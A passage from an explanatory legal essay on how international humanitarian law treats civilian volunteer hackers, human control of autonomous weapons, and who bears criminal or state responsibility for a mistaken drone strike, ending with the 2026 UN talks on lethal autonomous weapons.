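The volunteers are probably civilians. They would count as part of the armed forces without formally joining only if they belonged to an organized group under a command responsible to the state. Rodenhäuser thinks a group coordinating through open online channels would probably fail this test. Turns considered an older category, the *levée en masse*, in which inhabitants spontaneously take up arms as the enemy approaches. Its members must carry their arms openly, and Turns doubted that anyone could do that with software.

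As with the man at the machine gun in the bridge example, the enemy may attack civilian volunteers only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Additional Protocol I doesn't define direct participation. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance* uses three tests, and an act must meet all of them:

- The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
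- The act, or a coordinated military operation of which it is an integral part, must directly cause that harm.
- The act must be designed to support one party to the conflict and harm another.

The guidance isn't binding, and a substantial number of the experts who worked on it dissociated themselves from the result. Turns and Rodenhäuser nevertheless use its tests.

Cutting power to the air base meets the first test if it disrupts military operations, even if the blackout isn't an "attack". Blacking out only homes and shops would fail the test unless it was likely to cause death, injury or destruction. Oddly, volunteers who disable a base may therefore lose their protection, while those who black out a city keep it. Rodenhäuser explains that the test identifies participation of a military kind that justifies using force against a civilian. Those who black out a city may still violate IHL,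 and a state can prosecute them.

Turns applied the first test to real cases. The cyber operations against Estonia in 2007 caused widespread disruption but no known deaths or physical damage, so they would have failed it. Stuxnet, the malware that apparently damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, would have qualified as direct participation if civilians had used it during an armed conflict.

The second test causes more trouble when a volunteer does only part of the work.

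| What the volunteer does | Direct participation, according to Turns? | Direct participation, according to Rodenhäuser? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Develops general hacking tools | No | No |
| Finds a weakness in the grid's software | No | Possibly, if this is integral to a specific operation |
| Writes malware to exploit that weakness | No | Possibly, if this is integral to a specific operation |
| Enters the commands that cause the harm | Yes | Yes, if the other tests are met |

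Turns considered the programmer's contribution too remote because somebody else still had to use the program. That reading is strict, since the test also covers acts integral to a coordinated operation. A volunteer who writes code for a particular grid so that the military can black out a particular base seems to be contributing to such an operation. Rodenhäuser's reading fits that case better, and it still protects someone who writes a general tool that an army later adopts.

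The third test excludes criminals who shut down the grid purely for ransom. It also excludes people who sabotage their own country's base in protest against the war, if they aren't trying to help the enemy.

The *Tallinn Manual* also accepted that civilian hackers could become lawful targets, which attracted headlines such as Popular Science's *Why Legal Experts Say It's Okay To Kill A Civilian Hacker*. But hackers may be attacked only while they are taking part in hostilities, and the attacker must still consider the risk to other civilians nearby, such as the hacker's family. If a programmer finished a piece of malware in March and the army used it in June, it is doubtful that the enemy could lawfully attack the programmer in July for having written it. The ICRC urges armed forces to consider whether a cyber operation could stop a hacker without physical force.

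These questions now affect far more people than they did in 2013. Rodenhäuser describes groups with thousands of hackers in their online channels, including the IT Army of Ukraine, which says it aims to block Russian financial, infrastructure and government services. The pro-Russian group Killnet has reportedly disrupted hospital websites in Ukraine and allied countries. Many such operations probably don't amount to direct participation in hostilities, but an enemy may wrongly conclude that they do. The target country can also prosecute the volunteers under its ordinary criminal law, even for operations that comply with IHL.

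## Keeping people in control and deciding who is responsible

A volunteer who enters the command for a cyber attack is easy to identify as an attacker, but when an autonomous weapon destroys the wrong truck, many people may have contributed without any of them choosing that truck. Most proposals for dealing with this problem try to keep someone close enough to the attack to control it and be held responsible for it.

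### What "meaningful human control" adds

The best-known proposal is "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the weapons-review rule, called for it in April 2013, a month after Saxon's book came out. Other campaigners and many governments then took up the phrase at the United Nations but have never agreed on a definition. Article 36 wanted people to control individual attacks. It later explained that pressing a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts you, without understanding what you are firing at, doesn't count as meaningful control.

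The book's contributors had finished writing before the campaign began. Wagner uses the older idea of an operator "in the loop", which usually means someone who must approve each attack, while someone "on the loop" can only watch and override. Wagner says that remotely operated and automated weapons both have an operator in the loop, but also that automated weapons have no operator while in use. These statements are consistent only if loading the data beforehand counts as being in the loop. In that case, a commander who programs a boundary and a time limit into an autonomous weapon might also be in the loop.

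The word "meaningful" at least draws attention to what the person knows and can do. Suppose one operator supervises twenty drones that request approval whenever they find a target, and a request arrives every ten seconds. The operator is in the loop for every attack but can't properly check any of them. Wagner's requirement that a weapon abort or request human input when important information is missing has the same problem, because human input helps only if the human has more information than the weapon or more time to decide.

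The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For some weapons, the appropriate level could be quite low. Saxon notes that the directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it.

In the 2016 thesis, Saxon rejects the assumption that the important legal and moral questions depend on defining "semantic standards" for these weapons. That criticism seems to apply to meaningful human control, which isn't an established legal standard. Two governments could both endorse it and still build very different weapons. Saxon would rather ask which responsibilities people should never delegate to machines.

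Saxon sees speed as the main danger, so his thesis proposes an interdependent, or "co-active", design. It would slow weapons down enough for people to comply with the law, and leave to people the reasoning they do better than machines. For example, a drone might find and track a column of vehicles but wait for an officer to judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. Saxon's later book, *Fighting Machines* (2022), also argues for designs that let people and machines work as a team.

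This design gives engineers more guidance than the word "meaningful" does, but they would still have to decide how much to slow the weapon. Presumably it should be slow enough for a person to understand the attack, which is close to what the campaigners want. An army that slows its weapons for human judgement may also lose to one that doesn't, at least against targets that can shoot back.

### Legal advice before launch

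Alexander Bolt's chapter is about the legal adviser's role in the use of autonomous weapons. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders on applying the Protocol and the Geneva Conventions. The commander still makes the decision, so a commander who ignores good advice remains responsible for the attack.

In the Kabul case of 2001, the lawyers could reportedly object to a particular strike on the night. With an autonomous weapon, the lawyer may never see the target and would instead have to advise on the weapon's settings, such as the area, the time limit and the ceiling on civilian casualties. The lawyer would need to know how often the software makes mistakes and in what conditions, because knowing only that the weapon passed its review isn't enough to judge whether it is safe to use in, for example, a certain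 valley at dusk.

### Who could be guilty of a mistaken strike

Wagner thinks responsibility may be much harder to assign for autonomous weapons than for remotely operated or automated ones. It might fall on the programmer, the officials who brought the weapon into the armed forces, the commanders or the soldiers who deploy it. Wagner says lawyers must address this question.

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to destroy supply trucks. At dusk it mistakes a farm truck for a military one and kills nine labourers. Tests two years earlier had shown that the software sometimes makes this mistake in poor light.

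Killing civilians by mistake is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I as including recklessness, which roughly means that the attacker saw the risk and went ahead anyway. ICC judges have generally applied a stricter standard to crimes defined by their consequences, requiring the accused to have been virtually certain of the result.

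The soldier who launched the drone expected it to hit supply trucks. If nobody had told the soldier about the test results, the soldier did not intend to kill civilians and was unaware of the risk. The case against the soldier would be much stronger if the soldier had been watching the video, recognized the labourers and failed to abort the attack.

The commander who ordered the mission is a likelier defendant. If the commander had read the test report and knew that labourers drove home along that road every evening, a court using the tribunal's standard could find recklessness. A prosecution at the ICC might still fail, because knowing that a drone sometimes makes a mistake falls short of knowing that it will. (A commander who launches the drone in order to kill labourers has no such defence. The drone is then just the murder weapon.)

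The programmers knew about the defect, but they may have reported it and assumed that nobody would fly the drone at dusk. They also worked in peacetime, perhaps before anyone expected this war, which makes it harder to connect their work to a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime must generally do so for the purpose of facilitating it. Careless programming doesn't meet that test, though secretly programming the drone to attack farm trucks might.

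If the procurement officials read the test report and approved the drone without restricting its use in poor light, the state may have breached its duty to review the weapon properly. But a bad weapons review isn't in itself a war crime. To convict the officials, a prosecutor would have to connect them to an unlawful attack that they knew about and meant to assist.

The victims' families could try suing the manufacturer. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, passengers' relatives sued both the United States and companies that helped build the ship's air defence system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, relying on an exception in American law for the military's combat activities in wartime.

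### What a commander should have known

Commanders can also be held liable under the doctrine of superior responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes committed by forces under the commander's effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or, if it was too late for that, to punish them or refer them for investigation. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

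The deaths of the nine labourers don't fit this rule because the commander has no guilty subordinate. The drone has no intent, so it can't commit a crime, and the soldier who launched it didn't commit one either. Peter Margulies, whose work Saxon cites, proposed applying command responsibility to computer-guided weapons. But the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and forbids extending their definitions by analogy, so states would probably have to change the law before the ICC could treat a drone as a subordinate.

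Suppose the soldier deliberately changed the settings so that the drone would attack any truck in the valley. The commander then has a subordinate who may have committed a crime, and prosecutors would examine what the commander knew or should have known.

Charles Garraway's chapter is about superior responsibility in an era of unlimited information. International courts have disagreed about how far a commander must go to find out about crimes. In the *Čelebići* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held in 2001 that commanders could be held responsible only if they had information available that gave notice of possible crimes, even if they hadn't read it. Commanders had no general duty to look for more. In the 2009 case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, an ICC chamber interpreted "should have known" more strictly, as requiring commanders to actively inquire into what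 their troops are doing.

Modern networks narrow the difference between these standards. If the drone's new settings are in a log that the commander can open at any time, the information is arguably available even under the more lenient standard. But taken literally, that would make commanders responsible for knowing the contents of thousands of logs, more than anyone could read. A fairer test would be whether something, such as an automatic alert or a complaint from the valley, should have led the commander to check this log.

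A commander must also have failed to do something within their power. The ICC convicted Bemba in 2016, but its appeals judges overturned the conviction two years later, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops in another country. That argument would be less convincing for a commander who could have grounded a drone from headquarters.

A commander who has seen footage of the labourers the drone killed by mistake, and launches the drone again the next evening with the same settings, can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. This could make the commander directly responsible for the second strike, even if no subordinate is guilty.

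### The state and the accountability gap

A state can be responsible even if none of its soldiers is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. The victims don't have to identify a guilty person, but they have to show that the state broke a rule. Sending the drone out at dusk despite the test results looks like a failure to take feasible precautions. If careful testing had revealed no such defect, the state might not have broken any rule.

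Governments sometimes pay compensation without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on the airliner, as part of a settlement that ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. In his thesis, Saxon also considers applying principles from other fields, including "polluter pays", to states and arms manufacturers. Under that principle, they would presumably pay for the harm a weapon causes without waiting for a criminal conviction.

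An accountability gap exists when a weapon causes an unlawful result and no one can be held liable. In a 2023 article on "the human", Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. One can make the same objection to some claims about accountability, because human mistakes often go unpunished too. In 2015 an American aircrew killed 42 people in an attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a building the Taliban had seized. The American military found that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict. It disciplined 16 people but didn't classify the attack as a war crime, because it was unintentional.

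So the gap existed before autonomous weapons, but they could widen it. After Kunduz, investigators could ask the crew what they had seen and why they fired, and the answers might have revealed recklessness. In the drone case there is no gunner to question. Every drone of that type may also have the same defect, so one careless decision about software can cause many deaths in different places.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the UN talks that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong if accountability includes the state's duty to pay compensation. It is more persuasive for criminal liability, since someone who understands an attack and can stop it is much easier to prosecute for letting it continue. But even full control doesn't guarantee that someone is criminally liable, because the operator can still make an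 honest mistake.

### What the UN talks have decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia, the United States and others think existing law is sufficient. The chair of the convention's expert group said that other states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps.

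The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". Campaigners noticed the change. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title for 1 September 2026, during the group's second session of the year.

The draft's detailed measures matter more than the label. They include limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, much like the restrictions Schmitt and Thurnher discussed for a tank-hunting aircraft. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. Under the draft, responsibility can't be transferred to machines, and states must have effective ways to investigate incidents. In the case of the nine labourers,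 the army couldn't blame the drone, but a prosecutor would still have to work out whom to charge.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a possible agreement. The report's definition covers weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari welcomes the agreement but warns that the definition may be too broad. Where many networked sensors can supply data for an attack, a sensor might count as part of the weapon simply because it could contribute, and states might then have to include it in a weapons review.

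States also interpreted the text differently. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye said that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Under that interpretation, a commander could still set a drone's limits before launch and let it choose among the trucks.

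The Red Cross wanted stricter limits than those in the July draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which commented on the draft, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack the bridge from the earlier example, even while the ammunition trucks were using it, because the bridge is a military objective only through its use. The advantage of the rule is that a tank is much less likely than a bridge to become a civilian object before the weapon arrives.

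The convention's members could have opened treaty negotiations at their review conference in Geneva that November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed doing so. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

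The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty campaigner's point of view. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

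On 21 November the conference agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the convention. Such a process would remove the veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out.
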